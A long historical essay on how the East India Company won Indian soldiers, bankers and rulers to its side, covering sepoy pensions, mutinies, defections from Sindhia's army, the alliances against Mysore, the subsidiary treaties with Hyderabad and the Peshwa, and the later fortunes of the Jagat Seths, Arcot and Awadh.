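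Sepoys also needed a way to send money home to their villages. Under a regulation of 1790, a commanding officer gave the sepoy a ticket showing the sepoy's name, rank and the sum he wanted to send. The sepoy posted it to his family, who took it to the local British tax official and collected the cash from his treasury. The family no longer had to wait for a traveller they could trust to bring the money.

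In about 1780, the Company began to grant land in special settlements to soldiers too old or badly hurt to fight. Kolff compares these grants with an older practice in which Indian rulers gave fighting men rights over villages. Much of the land was forest or waste, so the veterans brought it into cultivation for the Company. Officials placed the largest settlement close to the estate of Bettiah, a powerful zamindar family in northern Bihar.

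Land grants did not always benefit the soldiers who received them. One settlement had about 5,600 bighas (the local unit of area) that nobody could cultivate, and nobody disputed its ownership. By 1797 the Ganges had changed course, the land had become valuable, and neighbouring zamindars were trying to take it. In 1810 several old soldiers petitioned to exchange their plots for cash. The following year the Company stopped making new grants in Bihar and Benares and relied more on cash payments. A disabled sepoy received 4 rupees a month, a havildar 7 and a subadar 25. A sepoy who had lost a limb or his sight, or had suffered another bad wound, received 3 rupees more, which brought his total to about a serving sepoy's basic pay.

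Unlike wages, these benefits tied a sepoy to one employer. If he deserted to the Marathas after fifteen years, he might earn the same monthly pay, but he would lose his pension. The promise of a pension was valuable only if the Company was likely to last another twenty years, so each victory made its offer more attractive.

### Mutiny and punishment

Sepoys also bargained by refusing to serve, as Indian soldiers had long done. Early in 1764 the Company's troops in Bihar demanded a reward that Mir Jafar had promised them. The Company gave each European private 40 rupees and offered each sepoy 6, then raised the sepoys' amount to 20 after they protested.

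In September 1764 a battalion imprisoned its British officers and refused to serve. Munro, the new commander, captured the mutineers and put the leaders before a court of Indian officers, which condemned 24 of them to death. Gunners tied the first men to the muzzles of cannon and fired. By Munro's account, his officers then warned him that the other sepoys would not allow any more executions. He loaded his guns with grapeshot, ordered the sepoys to lay down their arms, and continued the executions. About six weeks later his sepoys fought for him at Buxar and won.

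In the first protest, the sepoys negotiated successfully over pay, and the executions limited how far the next one could go. Shuja ud-Daula's army was only a few days' march away, and a whole battalion might have changed sides. Munro's executions by cannon made defection more dangerous, but they do not explain why young men were still volunteering on parade grounds in 1773.

The mutiny at Vellore, a fortress west of Madras, had a different cause. In 1806 the army's commanders ordered sepoys to wear a new turban, trim their beards, and appear on parade without caste marks or earrings. The turban looked like a European hat, and many sepoys feared that the government meant to make them Christians. Tipu Sultan's sons were living in the fort under guard. In July the sepoys rose and killed more than 100 Europeans, and some raised the flag of Mysore. Cavalry arrived from Arcot the same morning and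 killed several hundred sepoys. The Company executed others, some by cannon.

The government also cancelled the dress orders, and the directors recalled the governor of Madras. Respect for religion had been part of what the Company offered the sepoys, and they had enforced it, though many of them died.

European officers could bargain at much less risk than sepoys. In 1809 more than 90 per cent of the white officers in the Madras army joined a mutiny against the civilian governor. They seized forts and fought royal cavalry. The Company eventually recalled the governor, and the officers gained influence over its policy.

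Kolff thinks the sepoys' position had weakened by then because the Company had defeated or disarmed its rivals, leaving few other employers. The Company treated attempts to renegotiate terms as mutiny. Men still in service made up for some of their lost bargaining power by insisting more strongly on their status as pure Brahmins and respectable Rajputs. In his view, the sepoys had helped to destroy the competition for their service that had protected them, and the revolt of 1857 was their last attempt to recover it.

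The argument explains well why the sepoys lost bargaining power, but they could still leave. According to Alavi, 687 men deserted from the native infantry in 1822 and 8,322 in 1825, when the Company was at war in Burma. Few of these men can have expected to find another army to join, but they had farms, and many could go home.

### Buying Sindhia's officers

In 1803 the Company tried to take soldiers directly from an enemy. Daulat Rao Sindhia, the strongest Maratha ruler, had brigades of Indian infantry trained in the European manner. Benoît de Boigne, an officer from Savoy, had built them up for Sindhia's predecessor. A Frenchman, Pierre Perron, now commanded them, and many of his officers were British or had British fathers and Indian mothers.

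When war came that August, the governor-general, Lord Wellesley, offered terms by proclamation to officers who left Sindhia's service. Perron surrendered to the British in early September. Lucan, an officer who had left Sindhia's army, guided the British storming party at the fort of Aligarh. Other officers followed over the next weeks. Cooper, in *The Anglo-Maratha Campaigns and the Contest for India*, prints pension records that include two colonels, George Hessing and Hugh Sutherland, who had both been at Agra. Some of the Maratha sepoys at Agra also went over to the British.

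Cooper argues that the real contest for India was for control of what he calls the South Asian military economy, rather than any single decisive battle. Both sides bought men, muskets, cannon, horses and elephants in the same markets. Emrys Chew, reviewing Cooper's book for RUSI, a British defence institute, explains that soldiers could move easily between armies because European drill had made the troops interchangeable, though it had not made one side clearly superior. An officer trained in Sindhia's brigades could start work in the Company's army almost at once. According to Chew, Cooper rates Sindhia's sepoys as often better than the Company's, and considers espionage, bribery and arranged defections decisive for the British.

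The battle of Laswari on 1 November offers some support. Sindhia's infantry fought there with almost no European officers and nearly held their ground. General Gerard Lake, who defeated them, wrote that the result would have been extremely doubtful if French officers had commanded them.

The offer of pensions weakened Sindhia's army, but Lake still had to win the battle because the ordinary soldiers had not changed sides with their officers. Arthur Wellesley, the governor-general's brother, had lost about 1,600 men killed and wounded at Assaye in September. Anthony Pohlmann, a Hanoverian, was still commanding Sindhia's regular infantry there.

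It is also hard to know how many officers left Sindhia's service because of the Company's money. Perron had quarrelled with Sindhia's other commanders, and Sindhia had already chosen a replacement for him. Perron dismissed British officers when the war began, including some who had refused to fight their countrymen. These men might have left without a proclamation, although the prospect of a pension made it easier to refuse to fight. Others waited to see who was winning. Begum Samru, Sumru's widow, had five battalions with Sindhia's army in the south, as Coble describes. After the British took Delhi, she accepted their protection and remained their pensioner until her death in 1836.

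Roy's explanation begins earlier, with the Company's revenue. If he is right, the defections resulted from the Company's wealth, since only a government with dependable taxes could promise an officer a pension for life. Cooper could still be right too, because the Company had to spend its money to win wars, and Wellesley spent some of it on removing the enemy's officers. But control of the market would then be a later step in the Company's rise rather than its starting point.

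The Company also had much more complete control after the war than before it. In August 1803 Sindhia could still hire whomever he liked. His defeat left large numbers of Afghan, Rohilla and other horsemen without work. Some joined a cavalry regiment under James Skinner, the son of a Scottish officer and an Indian mother. Perron had dismissed Skinner that summer, and the Company had given him a command.

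## Why did Indian rulers ally with the Company instead of uniting against it?

A banker or a soldier could work for the Company without much caring what others in his trade did, but a ruler's safety depended on which side his neighbours took. Scholars of international relations describe his choice as one between balancing, which means joining with others against the stronger or rising side, and bandwagoning, which means joining that side in the hope of gain or safety.

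Indian rulers allied with the Company at some times and united against it at others. Around 1780 the Marathas, Mysore and Hyderabad formed a coalition against the Company. Ten years later the Marathas and Hyderabad helped the Company take half of Mysore.

Whether a ruler who allied with the Company was balancing against a threat or bandwagoning with the strongest power depends on whom he feared most. The Company was the richest power in India by the 1790s, so judging by wealth alone, anyone who joined it seems to have been bandwagoning. But the Nizam of Hyderabad feared the Marathas more than he feared the Company, so to him an alliance with the Company looked like a way to balance against them.

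### The coalition of 1780

The Company provoked the coalition of Haidar Ali of Mysore, the Nizam and the Marathas. *A Vindication of Warren Hastings* blames the government of Madras, which offended two of these powerful neighbours within a few weeks. In March 1779 its troops took Mahé, the French port through which Haidar Ali received his weapons, although he had warned that the port was under his protection. In April it made a treaty to rent the district of Guntur, north of Madras, from Basalat Jang. This offended the Nizam, who was intensely jealous of Basalat Jang, his brother. The Marathas were already at war with the Company over its support for Raghunathrao.

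Grant Duff (1826) writes in *From 1779 to 1782*, a chapter of his history of the Marathas, that the Nizam planned the coalition. Haidar joined on condition that the Marathas recognise his conquests south of the river Krishna, which he had taken from them, and accept a tribute of only 11 lakh rupees for all his lands. Mudhoji Bhonsle, the Maratha ruler of Nagpur, sent 30,000 horsemen towards Bengal.

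The coalition came close to succeeding. In September 1780 Haidar destroyed a Company detachment near Conjeeveram, inland from Madras. The following April the Marathas harried a second Company army, under General Goddard, as it retreated towards Bombay, killing or wounding 466 men. Because Haidar had French support, Kaushik Roy, writing in Nuova Antologia Militare's *Storia Militare Moderna (6)* (2025), considers this war France's last chance to destroy British rule in India.

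Warren Hastings, the governor-general, dealt with the members one at a time:

- Hyderabad had not yet started fighting. In February 1780 Hastings's government cancelled the Guntur treaty, which removed much of the Nizam's grievance. Later a false report spread that the emperor had granted Haidar the whole of the Deccan. The Nizam believed it and turned against Haidar.
- Nagpur had joined reluctantly, and its army took seven months to reach Cuttack, on the road to Bengal. Hastings had secretly promised Mudhoji 16 lakh rupees. Mudhoji's son, who commanded the army, asked for 50 lakh to go home but settled for the unpaid 13 lakh of the original sum. The Company also agreed to help Nagpur raise a loan and conquer a district it wanted from the Peshwa, and to hire 2,000 of its horsemen for use against Haidar.
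- Mahadji Sindhia held out until the war reached his own lands. In March 1781 a Company force surprised his camp at night and took thirteen guns. In October he signed a separate treaty, which gave him back his territory west of the river Jumna. He promised to stay neutral and to arrange a general peace.

The 16 lakh rupees the Company paid Mudhoji came to about £200,000, roughly a month's taxes from Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Grant Duff thought Mudhoji's horsemen could have plundered Bengal and burned its towns. By that estimate, the Company paid little compared with what it could have lost.

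Sindhia arranged the general peace at Salbai in May 1782, but the Peshwa's chief minister, Nana Fadnavis, delayed ratifying it for seven months. *From 1773 to 1784*, another of Grant Duff's chapters, describes how Nana used the delay. He told the British that he stood firmly by Haidar, while telling Haidar's envoys that the Marathas would join the British unless Haidar returned the lands south of the Krishna. Haidar died on 7 December, and the Peshwa's government ratified the treaty thirteen days later.

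Nana was already planning an alliance with the Nizam against Mysore. They met in June 1784, each with a large army. The Nizam wanted Ahmadnagar and Bijapur before he would commit himself. Nana offered only Bijapur, and only after they had won back some territory. They agreed in general terms to an alliance but set no date for the attack. Indian rulers evidently found it hard to unite against Mysore for much the same reasons they found it hard to unite against the Company.

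The Company used money and concessions to exploit these divisions, but its army also mattered. Kaushik Roy argues that collaboration was possible partly because the British were winning battles, and compares collaboration and coercion to the two strands of DNA. Sindhia's case fits this argument well, since he opened talks only after the night attack on his camp. Mudhoji became less willing to mediate when he heard of Haidar's victory.

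### The alliance against Tipu Sultan

Haidar's son Tipu soon gave both neighbours new reasons to fear him. He claimed Bijapur and told the Nizam to adopt Mysore's weights and measures. Late in 1787, after Tipu had attacked Maratha territory again, Nana offered the Company a defensive alliance. According to Grant Duff's *From 1787 to 1792*, the new governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, thought the alliance essential to the safety of British India. He still turned the offer down because Parliament had forbidden him to accept it.

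Pitt's India Act of 1784 barred the governor-general from starting a war, or making a treaty that might lead to one, without orders from London. He could act on his own only if an enemy had attacked the Company or its allies, or was clearly preparing to.

The Nizam also wanted an ally. He had concluded that his state was the weakest of the four great powers in India and that one of the others would otherwise annex it. He most feared the Marathas, his neighbours, who claimed a share of his taxes. He preferred to ally with Tipu, a fellow Muslim ruler, but his trusted minister Mir Abdul Qasim recommended the English. The Nizam sent envoys to both. Tipu agreed to an alliance if their families intermarried, but the Nizam haughtily refused the marriage and the talks ended.

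Cornwallis could not legally offer the Nizam a new treaty, so in 1789 he wrote him a letter and declared it as binding as one. A treaty of 1768 had provided for the conquest of part of Mysore. Cornwallis promised that if the Company ever gained this territory, it would keep its earlier commitments to the Nizam and the Marathas about it. He also promised to lend the Nizam two battalions whenever he asked, provided he never used them against the Company's allies named in the letter, who did not include Tipu.

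Tipu saw this as an alliance against him and, according to EBSCO's *Mysore Wars*, as a breach of his 1784 peace with the Company. On 29 December 1789 he attacked the fortified lines of Travancore, a Company ally in the far south-west, which gave Cornwallis lawful grounds for war. An article on Scroll.in argues that the ruler of Travancore had been raising tensions at the Company's request. If so, the attack would have surprised Cornwallis less than it seemed to.

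Nana made his own proposals as soon as he heard of the attack, and the Company accepted them with slight changes. The treaty of June 1790 had these main terms:

- The Marathas and Hyderabad would attack Tipu's northern lands with 25,000 horsemen before and during the rains, and with everything they had afterwards.
- If Cornwallis asked for another 10,000 horsemen, the allies would supply them within a month at the Company's expense.
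- The Company would lend two battalions to each ally, who would pay what they cost the Company.
- The three would divide all conquests equally, except for anything the English took before the others entered the war.
- If Tipu attacked one of them after the peace, the other two would help.

The Company's allies were slow to mobilise. When its battalions reached the Maratha commander in June, only about 2,000 horsemen had assembled. Tipu's envoys stayed at Poona until August because the Marathas hoped he would pay them to remain neutral. Grant Duff thinks the Marathas never meant to break with the English and just saw a chance to get money from Tipu, who owed them tribute. The Marathas and the Company's detachment then spent twenty-nine weeks besieging the fort of Dharwar.

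But Cornwallis needed his allies. In 1791 he beat Tipu outside Seringapatam, the capital of Mysore, but had to abandon the siege because his army was running out of supplies. The Marathas arrived unexpectedly and relieved his army. The three armies came back together the next year and forced Tipu to give up half his territory, hand over two of his sons as hostages and promise an indemnity of 330 lakh rupees.

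### Were the allies short-sighted?

Many historians have thought that the Marathas and the Nizam helped to destroy Mysore, the one state that might have stopped the Company, because they did not understand the danger. The economists Mandar Oak and Anand Swamy disagree. In *Myopia or strategic behavior?* (2012), they examined the negotiations before the war and concluded that the allies were acting strategically in their own interest.

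Oak and Swamy (2009) had set out the general argument three years earlier in *Commitment and Conquest*. They point out that the Company's military strength, though useful, might have frightened its rivals into uniting. They think this did not happen because Indian rulers could trust the Company's promises more than one another's. In a revised version, Oak and Swamy (2010) are more cautious. They accept that the Company's strength and the rulers' mutual distrust both mattered, and add that the Company's credibility, though imperfect, was essential.

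Tirthankar Roy, quoted in Open magazine, says that many Indians wanted the British in power because they did not trust other Indians. This can only be part of the explanation, because a ruler who distrusted his neighbours also needed a reason to trust a foreign company with a large army. Oak and Swamy argue that by 1790 Pitt's India Act had given rulers that reason. In their account, the Act changed the Company's behaviour by limiting unprovoked wars, so its allies could reasonably expect it not to attack them next.

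The events that Grant Duff records support much of this. The allies knew about the danger. *History of Tipu Sultan* notes that Tipu had warned the Nizam and the Marathas about British designs and tried to form a confederacy of Indian rulers. But Tipu was not a neutral adviser, since he and his father had taken land from both. The Nizam delayed signing until July 1790 while he tried to get a British guarantee against the Marathas. Nana insisted on an equal share of conquests.

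The peace terms are perhaps the best evidence. According to *A Thwarted “Westphalian Moment” in South Asia?* (2025), the allies debated whether to remove Tipu's dynasty and divide all of Mysore, but eventually left him ruling a smaller kingdom. None of them used the phrase "balance of power", but much suggests that they were thinking of it. A ruler who saw no danger in the Company would have had less reason to leave its strongest enemy in place. But Cornwallis also wanted these terms, so they do not show that the Indian allies restrained him.

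The evidence on the Act itself is more mixed. Cornwallis's refusal in 1787 might have built trust, because he turned down an alliance he badly wanted. Nana could see that the Company had passed up a chance to attack Mysore, whether or not he knew what the statute said. But two years later Cornwallis got round the law with his letter to the Nizam, which Grant Duff considered more objectionable than an open defensive alliance.

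The Company had also found allies well before 1784. Fateh Singh, the Maratha ruler of Baroda, joined it in January 1780, but only after Goddard had marched an army into Gujarat. The Company did not have a good record of honouring treaties. In 1769 it made a defensive alliance with Haidar, but it failed to help him when the Marathas invaded Mysore soon afterwards, according to EBSCO.

The Act could even make the Company a worse ally, because the restraint that stopped it from attacking its allies also discouraged it from defending them. After the war Cornwallis proposed that the three partners guarantee one another's territory, but the Marathas refused because they still meant to collect what they claimed from the Nizam. They went to war with him in 1795, as James Mill recounts in *The History of British India, vol. 6*. The new governor-general, Sir John Shore, kept the Company out of the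 war, and the Marathas won at Kharda.

Lord Wellesley arrived in 1798 and, although the restriction was still in force, conquered more of India than any governor-general before him. Oak and Swamy argue persuasively that the allies of 1790 had considered the risk. But the protection British law gave them depended heavily on who was governor-general and lasted less than a decade.

### A game with numbers

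Rulers can end up worse off by joining the Company even if none of them is short-sighted. Suppose the Nizam and Nana each have to choose between standing with Tipu against the Company and joining the Company against Tipu. The numbers below are invented and represent everything a ruler cares about in the long run, including land, income and independence.

Each ruler starts with 10. If both stand with Tipu, they contain the Company and keep their 10. If only one joins the Company, he gains 4 in conquered land but loses 2 because the Company will be more dangerous afterwards, so he ends with 12. The ruler he abandoned loses 6 and ends with 4. If both join, they share the conquests and gain 2 each, but each loses 5 because nobody is left to contain the Company, so both end with 7.

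| | Nana stands with Tipu | Nana joins the Company |
|---|---|---|
| The Nizam stands with Tipu | Nizam 10, Nana 10 | Nizam 4, Nana 12 |
| The Nizam joins the Company | Nizam 12, Nana 4 | Nizam 7, Nana 7 |

If Nana stands with Tipu, the Nizam gets 12 by joining the Company and 10 by holding out. If Nana joins the Company, the Nizam gets 7 by joining and 4 by holding out. The Nizam does better by joining in both cases, and so does Nana. So both join and get 7 each, although both can see that they would have got 10 each by standing with Tipu.

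This result needs several assumptions.

1. Nobody can punish a deserter. If Nana could make the Nizam pay 3 for abandoning him, desertion would leave the Nizam with 9, which is less than 10. The coalition could then hold, as long as each man expected the other to stay in it. Nana did threaten Mudhoji Bhonsle with vengeance for making his deal in 1781, and Mudhoji became reluctant to admit to the agreement.

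2. The rulers choose only once. Suppose instead that they face the same choice every year, that the numbers are yearly incomes, and that one desertion ends cooperation for good. A deserter gets 12 this year and 7 in every later year, while a loyal partner gets 10 every year. If a ruler values next year's income at a fraction *w* of this year's, loyalty pays when 10/(1 − *w*) is at least 12 + 7*w*/(1 − *w*), which works out as *w* of 0.4 or more. A secure ruler could easily be that patient. One who expected to lose his throne next season could not.

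3. The Company keeps its promises. Suppose that it does so with probability *p*, and that a ruler whom it betrays ends with 3. If Nana stands with Tipu, the Nizam can expect 12*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 9*p*, from joining the Company. This beats 10 only if *p* is above 7/9, or about 78 per cent. If *p* lies between 25 and 78 per cent, each ruler does best by copying the other.

4. A united front is really worth 10. If Tipu would use a victory over the Company to attack his partners, standing with him might be worth only 6. Joining the Company together would then give both rulers more than resisting together.

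Oak and Swamy's argument concerns the third assumption. If the Act raised the Company's reliability from, say, 50 per cent to 80, rulers who might otherwise have stayed united would each have wanted to join the Company whatever the other did.

The fourth assumption is the weakest for 1790. Tipu had recently fought the Marathas and threatened the Nizam, and both had lost land to Mysore. Although later events show that they would have been better off containing the Company, a victory for Tipu may have looked at least as dangerous in 1790. If so, they were choosing the less threatening neighbour rather than being caught in a trap.

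### Hyderabad's treaties of 1798 and 1800

After Kharda, the Nizam relied more on his own force trained by French officers, which had more than 10,000 men by 1798. Britain was then at war with France, and Tipu was seeking French help. Wellesley wanted the French officers out of Hyderabad, and the Nizam wanted protection from the Marathas, so they agreed on a subsidiary alliance. The treaties of September 1798 and October 1800, printed in Aitchison's collection, introduced it in two stages.

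The main clauses of the 1798 treaty worked as follows:

1. The Company's force in Hyderabad grew from two battalions to six, with 6,000 sepoys, and became permanent. The Nizam could no longer treat these men as extra help for one campaign.
2. The Nizam would pay about 24.2 lakh rupees a year (around £300,000) in four instalments. This came to almost 34 rupees a month for each sepoy, nearly five times a Bengal sepoy's basic pay, because it also covered officers, guns and supplies.
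3. If he fell behind, the Company could deduct the arrears from the money it owed him each year for the Northern Circars. The Nizam regarded this money as tribute from a tenant, according to a letter of 1781 cited in *The Origins of Indirect Rule in India* (2015). Now the Company could keep it as security.
4. The troops would protect the Nizam and put down serious rebellions, but they would not do routine tax collection.
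5. The Nizam would dismiss his French officers, break up their regiments and employ no other Europeans without the Company's consent.
6. The Company would try to settle his disputes with the Peshwa.

The fifth clause took effect in October. The French-trained troops had mutinied over their pay, and the Company's battalions surrounded their camp and disarmed them without a battle. This left the Nizam with no modern force outside the Company's control. The next year, the battalions he was paying for marched with the Company's army to Seringapatam. Tipu died there, and the Nizam received another share of Mysore.

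The treaty of 1800 then made the arrangement much harder to leave:

1. The Company promised to defend the Nizam against unprovoked attack by any power. He had asked for a guarantee of this sort in 1790.
2. The force grew to eight battalions of sepoys and two regiments of cavalry, about 9,000 men.
3. In place of the cash subsidy, the Nizam gave the Company, permanently, the land he had gained from Mysore in 1792 and 1799, with some exchanges to make a clearer border.
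4. In wartime most of the Company's force would take the field with 6,000 infantry and 9,000 cavalry of his own.
5. He would not negotiate with any other state without first informing and consulting the Company, and he would accept its decision in disputes with his neighbours.
6. The Company disclaimed any concern with his family, subjects and servants, over whom his authority remained absolute.

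Both sides had reasons to prefer land to cash. The Company had already struggled to collect money from Mir Jafar and the rulers of Awadh and Arcot, and with land it did not have to worry about arrears. The Nizam no longer had to make a heavy yearly payment, and he kept the lands he had held before the wars.

The exchange took away nearly all he had gained by siding with the Company. He had fought beside it twice and won territory both times, but by the end of 1800 the Company had most of that land. He also lost his bargaining position. He could no longer withhold money, because the Company had its payment in advance, or look for another protector, because he could not lawfully negotiate with anyone else. The Company also had the strongest army in his country.

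In 1790 the Nizam signed a treaty as one of three equal parties. The 1800 treaty divided sovereignty, leaving him master of his household and subjects while the Company controlled his foreign relations. *The Origins of Indirect Rule in India* opens with a passage in which Edward Keene, a scholar of international relations, describes colonial orders as dividing sovereignty in this way, whereas the European system recognised states as equals.

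The Nizam of Hyderabad still got what he had wanted most. The Marathas did not defeat Hyderabad again, and his family kept its throne until after the British left India. A ruler who believed he would otherwise lose his state altogether could reasonably have accepted these terms.

### The treaty of Bassein

Edward Thompson writes that by the end of the century only the British and the Marathas counted as great powers, and every other state acknowledged the influence of one or the other. Nana kept the Company's troops out of Poona until he died in 1800. Sindhia and his rival Holkar then fought for control of the Peshwa, Baji Rao II. Baji Rao was Raghunathrao's son, and in 1779, when he was four, his father had taken him to Goddard's camp to seek the Company's protection.

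The Peshwa, Baji Rao II, sought the Company's help again after Holkar defeated his army outside Poona in October 1802. He fled to Bassein, near Bombay, and on 31 December signed a treaty much like the Nizam's. He accepted at least 6,000 Company infantry and gave up land worth 26 lakh rupees a year to pay for them. He also agreed to consult the Company before dealing with other states and to let it settle his disputes with Hyderabad and Baroda. The Company restored him to power in Poona in May 1803.

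Sindhia and the ruler of Nagpur would not accept a Company army at the Peshwa's capital, and they went to war that August. Like the coalition of 1780, they were balancing against the Company, but with far fewer partners. The Peshwa, the Nizam and Baroda were now on the Company's side, and the Company had installed Mysore's ruler. Holkar stayed out until the other two had lost, then fought the Company alone in 1804. Each subsidiary alliance had removed a possible member from any later coalition, so rulers who waited to resist had fewer potential allies.

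### Did local ties decide the conquest?

In *Networks of Domination* (2014), the political scientist Paul MacDonald compares British expansion in India, South Africa and Nigeria. He argues that superior weapons and armies were not enough, and that conquerors did best when they could recruit local collaborators and exploit divisions among the elite. Their chances of success depended on their social ties to powerful local people and on those people's ties to one another.

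Several of the Company's successes fit his argument. Hastings knew that Mudhoji Bhonsle made no political decision without his minister, Dewakar Pant, and that the Nizam had influence over Pant. Mir Abdul Qasim argued for the English at Hyderabad when his master leaned towards Tipu. Warrior chiefs in the south who were losing their independence to Mysore supplied the Company with men and used its support to strengthen their own local power. The Peshwa fled to Bassein after the Marathas split among themselves, without the Company having to divide them.

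Yet the Company did not always need to accept the help it was offered. In 1781 a group of dispossessed Maratha landholders offered to hand over the hill forts near Bombay. In return they wanted their old rights back, whatever valuables they could plunder, and 50,000 rupees for each large fort. The Bombay government rejected the plan after full consideration. Evidently plenty of people were willing to collaborate, but Bombay was then desperately short of money.

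The French defeat at Hyderabad is harder to explain with MacDonald's argument. In early 1798 the French had closer ties to the Nizam's government than the Company did, because French officers commanded his best infantry, but they lost this position within a few months. The Company could offer the Nizam protection against the Marathas and had troops nearby to enforce the bargain, while France had no army within reach. Ties gave both the French and the Company access to the Nizam, but he chose between them based on what they could do for him.

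*Creating an Early Colonial Order* (2021) goes further in the other direction, arguing that colonial rule depended on large-scale military violence from the start and that war was central to how the Company built its government. The fighting of 1803 supports this view, since the treaty of Bassein made the Peshwa an ally but the Company still had to defeat Sindhia's army in the field.

A fair test would compare cases where the Company had similar ties but different military strength. The nearest Indian example is the Maratha country in 1779 and 1803, when the Company backed first Raghunathrao and then his son Baji Rao as claimants to the Peshwa's power. In January 1779 its army surrendered at Wadgaon while trying to take Raghunathrao to Poona. In 1803 it installed Baji Rao there without a battle. By then the Company had far more revenue, a larger army and Hyderabad's support, and the Marathas,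 who had united against Raghunathrao, were fighting one another. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the Company's greater strength from that of the divisions among the elite that MacDonald describes.

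## What became of the people who backed the Company?

The fate of the Company's Indian partners depended less on their past services than on whether the Company still needed something from them. Some ended up as landowners or reigning princes, and others went bankrupt. The Company restored the Peshwa Baji Rao II to power at Poona in 1803, but he turned against it in 1817, lost, and spent the rest of his life near Kanpur on a pension of 8 lakh rupees a year.

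### The bankers

The Jagat Seths did much of the work of a treasury for the nawabs of Bengal. According to Banglapedia's *Jagat Sheth*, zamindars paid their taxes through the family's banking house, and the nawabs used it to send their yearly payment to Delhi. The house also minted coins and bought much of the gold and silver that foreigners brought to Bengal.

The family gave the English large sums before and after Plassey and kept its influence under Mir Jafar. Mahtab Rai and his cousin Swarup Chand had helped to overthrow Mir Jafar's predecessor in 1757 because they feared him. In 1763 Mir Qasim, whom the Company had put on the throne, ordered both men killed while he was losing a war against it.

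The Jagat Seths' heirs remained the Company's bankers for several years but lost much of the work. After 1765 the Company bought its exports with Bengal's taxes instead of imported silver, which probably left the family with less metal to buy and mint. The Company then moved the treasury from Murshidabad to Calcutta, in 1772 according to Leonard and 1773 according to Banglapedia. The family still had preferential rates at the Murshidabad mint but could no longer afford to make full use of them. The last Jagat Seth inherited the title in 1912.

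*Bengal banker Jagat Seth who gave loans to East India Company*, a book excerpt in ThePrint, blames Mahtab Rai for treating the Company as just another client when it was a rival in trade. It also suggests that he could have taken power himself, which is hard to believe of a banker without an army. Its argument that he failed to see how much his family owed to the state is more convincing. The family had grown rich by handling a nawab's money, and a foreign company with its own treasury needed their services much less.

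Bankers in western India kept the Company's business for longer because Bombay still depended on money from Bengal. But in 1807 Rickards, a senior official at Bombay, urged the governor-general to set up a General Bank that would move money and credit all over India. He wanted it to free merchants from "the artifices of shroffs", whose influence on trade and exchange he called pernicious. Subramanian finds this ironic, since Bombay had relied on these bankers' credit during its wars.

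In 1795 the Company's government in Calcutta told Bombay to reduce the influence of the shroffs, or Indian bankers, on the exchange rate, but it still needed them too much to replace them. By 1807 Tipu was dead, the Marathas had lost a war, and the Company collected taxes across much of northern India. It could therefore consider replacing the shroffs with a bank of its own. The government had helped to found a bank in Calcutta in 1806, and Bombay got one in 1840. In 1835 the Company also introduced a uniform rupee, which took away much of the money changers' work. The shroffs lost their hold on government business, but Indian merchants were still sending one another hundis (bills of exchange) in the twentieth century.

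Some bankers found the Company much better to deal with than earlier rulers. A governor had extorted money from Khushalchand of Ahmedabad in the 1720s, but in 1802 a Company officer accepted a bond from Vakhatchand, of the same family, as security for revenue that a Maratha chief owed. In a letter that Sheth quotes, the officer called the bond one of the most unexceptionable in the country.

### Arcot

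Muhammad Ali, the nawab of Arcot, owed his throne to the Company and paid for its troops in return. He rarely had enough cash, so from about 1760 he borrowed from the Company's employees at Madras.

Menon's *The Carnatic Debts and the Agrarian Crisis of the Eighteenth Century* describes how the nawab's debt grew. The lenders charged 36 per cent a year at first, then 25 and 20. As security, the nawab let them collect the taxes of whole districts, which left him with less money for the Company's next demand, so he borrowed again. A member of the Madras council could press the nawab to pay the Company and then lend him the money privately.

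In 1766 the Company ordered the interest cut to 10 per cent. The nawab was afraid his lenders would abandon him, so he added the unpaid interest to the principal, increased the total by 20 per cent, and agreed to pay 10 per cent interest on the result. For example, a debt of £100 with £20 of unpaid interest would become £144, with yearly interest of £14.40. In 1767 the nawab owed £880,000, and his creditors held the taxes of fifteen districts, worth about £320,000 a year. Menon doubts that the nawab had received even £100,000 of the debt in cash.

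When the directors in London learned of the loans in 1769, they dissolved the Madras council. They suspected that the creditors had pushed the Company into its first war with Mysore to win land whose taxes could repay the loans.

The nawab had his own reasons for wanting that war. Wibulsilp finds that Madras had promised him the throne and territory of Mysore, and that he was furious when Madras made peace. He also wanted Tanjore, a rich kingdom to the south. According to one witness, the raja of Tanjore was paying the governor of Madras 30,000 pagodas (gold coins worth about eight shillings each) a year for his friendship, and the nawab outbid him with 100,000, or about £40,000. The first expedition against Tanjore ended in a negotiated peace. In 1773 the nawab offered to pay for ten Company battalions instead of seven and promised the council and officers large rewards. The Company's army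 took Tanjore for him within a few months.

In 1776 the Company's directors made Muhammad Ali, the nawab of Arcot, return Tanjore to its raja. The nawab's creditors had been counting on Tanjore's taxes, and that August a majority of the Madras council arrested the governor, Lord Pigot, who had restored the raja. Pigot died in custody the next year.

Pitt's India Act of 1784 called for an inquiry into the debts, but ministers in London accepted the creditors' claims and charged them to Arcot's revenues. The politician Edmund Burke attacked the decision in *Mr. Burke's Speech, on the Motion Made for Papers* (1785), arguing that a debt was a fraud if the lender had given nothing for it. He cited an official total of £4.44 million. A speaker in an 1806 debate recorded in Hansard, the parliamentary record, put the registered debts at about £2.8 million. When the Company took over Arcot in 1801,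 it found that 90 per cent of the bonds in circulation were spurious.

Arcot's Indian bankers fared worse than the Company's employees, because the Company did not enforce the debts owed to them.

Muhammad Ali died in 1795, aged about 78, and his son Umdat ul-Umara succeeded him. After Tipu's death in 1799, the British found papers in his capital. Lord Wellesley said they proved that both nawabs had secretly corresponded with Tipu, but the historian James Mill thought they proved nothing. *The Marquess Wellesley, K.G. in India, 1798-1805*, an admiring manuscript essay, accepts Umdat ul-Umara's guilt and calls his death in July 1801 lucky. The Company offered the succession to his son, who refused its terms, and then to the son's cousin, who accepted them. The new nawab kept the title and a fifth of the revenue, while the Company took over the government.

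The nationalist historian R. C. Dutt, whom Menon quotes, contrasted Mir Qasim, a strong ruler who died in exile, with Muhammad Ali, a weak one who lived to old age in luxury and debt. Wibulsilp's evidence makes it hard to call Muhammad Ali weak. He kept perhaps 20,000 soldiers of his own, courted the French and the Dutch, and used the British king's minister against the Company. But the Company's council at Madras commanded the best troops he paid for, and he had to buy its consent before he could use them.

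### Awadh

The alliance served Awadh well at first. Shuja ud-Daula's wife, Bahu Begam, helped him pay the indemnity that got him most of his state back in 1765. In 1773 he bought Kora and Allahabad from the Company for 50 lakh rupees. The next year he hired a Company brigade and conquered the neighbouring Rohillas. When he died in 1775, he ruled more land than he had before Buxar.

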